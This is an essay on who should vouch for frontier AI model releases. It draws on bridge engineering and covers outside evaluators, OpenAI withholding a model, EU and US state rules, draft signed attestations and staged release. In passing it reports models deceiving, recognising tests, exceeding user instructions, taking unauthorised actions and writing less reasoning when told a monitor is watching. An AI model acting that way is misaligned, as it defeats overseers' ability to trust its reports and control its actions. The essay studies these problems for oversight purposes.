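British highway authorities require a separate firm to check an unconventional bridge, using the firm's own calculations. METR's review of Mythos 5.2 is among the nearest equivalents in AI. METR (2026) worked without pay, so it did not face the pressure on a checker who hopes to be hired again. It tested the model through the same kind of connection that customers use and received some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully, but said it was uncertain.

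METR disclosed these terms, so readers can allow for them, but it still saw only what the developer chose to show it. Apollo Research (2026), which also tests models, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals, because a deceptive model that recognises tests could otherwise look harmless. Apollo warns that without this access, governments may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Deeper access is possible, since METR used much more internal information in a broader assessment, finished in October, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

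Outside checks have already led to one discovery. Anthropic found the overlooked transcripts containing the January incident while gathering material to share with METR. But the evaluators are still learning how to run these checks as well. AISI ran its July test with a live internet connection, and has since tightened its security. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) sets out the institute's methods, so other evaluators can criticise or copy them. These evaluators are partly writing their own standards as they work, without the kind of established code that an engineer uses to check a bridge.

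### Control and the power to refuse

OpenAI gave the clearest example of a refusal on 28 September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also did worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

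The decision shows that test results can stop a commercially important launch even when no law requires anyone's signature. It doesn't show who could have stopped the launch if the company's leaders had wanted to go ahead. Jain gave the public explanation, but under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or a designee, decides whether to deploy a model and accepts the remaining risk. A board committee oversees those decisions and can delay a launch.

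The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigned deployment decisions jointly to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. The company has since changed parts of its governance, as its August risk report notes. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework leaves these decisions to corporate governance bodies and names no individual.

None of these arrangements separates the power to refuse from the company's interest in releasing the model. A chief executive has the authority that responsible charge requires, but probably did not direct the tests. The head of safety may have directed them but lack the final say. The company may then need only one manager willing to sign, as it did when Joseph Kilminster signed the Challenger recommendation. An AI company could fix part of this problem by making the person who leads the evaluation the designated decision-maker,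 and by telling an outside authority whenever it overrules or replaces that person.

### What the rules ask for in 2026

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is the most detailed of the current rules. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that accepts the safety chapter must set measurable tiers of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, leave a safety margin and generally use qualified outside evaluators. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model and make clear who in the company is responsible for risks. But the developer proposes its own tiers and margin, which leaves the standard vague, like a building code that requires beams to be adequately strong but lets each engineer decide how strong that is.

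The AI Act requires a named person's signature in one place. A provider of a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, must issue a declaration that the system complies with the Act, giving the name and function of the person who signs. This requirement covers particular applications, not frontier models as such. The provider takes sole responsibility, so the signer is not personally answerable for the declaration as an engineer is for a seal. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards explaining how to comply were unfinished. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 gave December 2027 as the latest start date for most such uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

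Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common pattern that American states have settled on. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model. It also bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe roughly as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, but it doesn't set an acceptable probability of one.

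New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, legislators narrowed it to developers with revenue above $500 million and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act also lets a new state office write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so New York could add more specific requirements without a new law.

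Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The auditor must have shown expertise in the safety of frontier models and must assess whether the company substantially complies with the law and has adequate internal controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure towards verification. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Accountants have such standards for checking records and controls, but there are few generally accepted standards for judging whether a frontier model's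 safety tests were good enough.

| Rule | What someone must vouch for | Personal signature for a model's safety |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The company reports its own risk assessment and why it finds the risk acceptable | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A named signatory declares, for the company, that the system complies with the Act | No, only for compliance |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The company publishes a framework and reports serious incidents | No |
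| Illinois SB 315 | An outside auditor assesses compliance and internal controls | No |

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required a chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance and describe how they had verified it.

### Two draft attestations

Someone who had led a thorough evaluation could truthfully sign a statement like this today:

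> I directed the safety evaluation of this version of the model, with the safeguards in Annex A, for the users described there. Annex B lists every test my team planned and every result, including failures and tests we abandoned. It also gives our estimate of how often the model recognised that it was being tested, though we do not know how much this changed its behaviour. Annex C lists every serious incident and unresolved warning I know of and describes how I searched for them. The outside evaluators in Annex D had the access stated there, and I attach their unedited comments. The results meet the release criteria that the company fixed before testing, except where I say otherwise. I had the authority to stop this release. I do not guarantee how the model will behave.

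Nearly every sentence concerns what the signer did or knew, so an investigator could check it against the company's records. The sentence about authority is true only if the company has delegated the decision, which OpenAI's framework would allow. The sentence about criteria would require the company to write them down before anyone knew the results. This would make it harder to find a more lenient threshold afterwards, as prosecutors say the signers at Brumadinho did.

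Nobody could honestly sign this one:

> This model is safe for general use. It will stay within its instructions, and its safeguards will prevent catastrophic misuse.

General use includes tasks that no customer has thought of yet. AISI states that developers cannot yet guarantee that such systems will always behave as intended. Structural engineers have far better evidence about buildings than developers have about these systems, yet even they would refuse to write that a building "will" perform as intended.

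A compromise in which the signer states an opinion that the risk of catastrophe is "low", as Anthropic does in its own name, would give a licensing board nothing more to enforce than the narrow statement does. The signer could sincerely believe it, but the board could not say what failure rate "low" allows. It could discipline the signer only for how he or she reached the opinion, which the narrow statement already covers.

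### Whether the narrow statement is worth having

A person who must list every abandoned test and unresolved warning has a reason to ask colleagues about them. The same argument was made for requiring a seal on the Merrimack Valley gas plans. Laws such as SB 53 already forbid false statements by the company, but in a large organisation each employee can assume that somebody else has checked. A signed statement can also reveal disagreement, because if the usual signer refuses and someone else signs, a regulator who receives every statement can notice the change and ask the usual signer about it. Preparing the statement would add little work, because developers already run most of the tests and publish long reports about them.

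Critics could fairly reply that few people will read the annexes, and that customers and legislators will see a responsible person's signature and conclude that the model is safe, even though the statement ends with a disclaimer that it does not guarantee safety. The Association for Computing Machinery had the same fear about licensing programmers. A regulator might even ask fewer questions about a model that comes with a signature. The dam at Brumadinho collapsed despite signed stability declarations. The signer could also become a convenient person to blame for a decision that the whole company wanted. And if the release criteria stay the same for years, developers may train models to meet them without making the models any safer.

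The narrow statement seems worth having if it goes to someone who can act on it and has no legal status as a safety certificate. It would then work like an engineer's record of assumptions, which helps the next checker find what is missing. If it became the only condition for release, the objection about false assurance would be much stronger, because everyone involved would want it signed even though what the signer could honestly state would not justify release. Making signers liable for malpractice, as Chinmayi Sharma proposes, might make them more careful but would also encourage them to write the statement as narrowly as possible.

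### Staged release and the observational method

Developers can also release a model to a few vetted organisations first, watch what happens, then widen access if all goes well or withdraw it if the model causes trouble. This resembles Ralph Peck's observational method for digging in uncertain ground. Anthropic's separate access tiers for Fable and Mythos are a start, although they mainly limit misuse by people and do not test the model step by step.

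A full version would need a trigger with a number. Suppose a company decides that it must stop a release before the model has taken 100 minor unauthorised actions, and that the model takes two a day. If monitors notice each action within a day and the company needs three days to restrict access, the trigger can be no higher than

$$100 - 2 \times (1 + 3) = 92.$$

The figures are illustrative. If it takes 200 days to discover the actions, roughly the delay in finding the January incident, the same calculation gives $100 - 2 \times (200 + 3) = -306$, and no trigger would be early enough. A company using this method would therefore first have to show how quickly it notices failures, which it could test by planting some.

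Peck's engineers also had a theory of the soil, so they could predict how far a wall would move in the worst credible ground and recognise a reading that didn't fit. AI developers can't make comparable predictions. Among the limitations of its own assessment, Anthropic's risk report lists sudden changes in capabilities and tendencies as models grow. A model might behave well for a thousand users and then fail badly when the next customer connects it to a new tool, with no gradual change beforehand to measure.

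Unlike a surveyor's measurements of a clay wall, monitoring an AI model can change the behavior being measured. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching. Developers can reduce the problem by not announcing their monitors and by recording actions as well as reasoning, but AISI's sandbox results suggest that actions alone will sometimes look innocent.

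Excavation engineers can usually add props or refill the hole. An AI company can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot undo an attack on somebody else's computers or recall a model that people have downloaded. Once customers depend on the product, the company also faces commercial pressure to move the trigger, as the contractor's engineers did with the wall at Nicoll Highway. Staged release makes most sense for failures that are frequent, visible and easy to reverse, such as bad summaries of discharge letters. For a rare catastrophic failure, the company needs the evidence before the first stage, which means before its own staff begin using the model.
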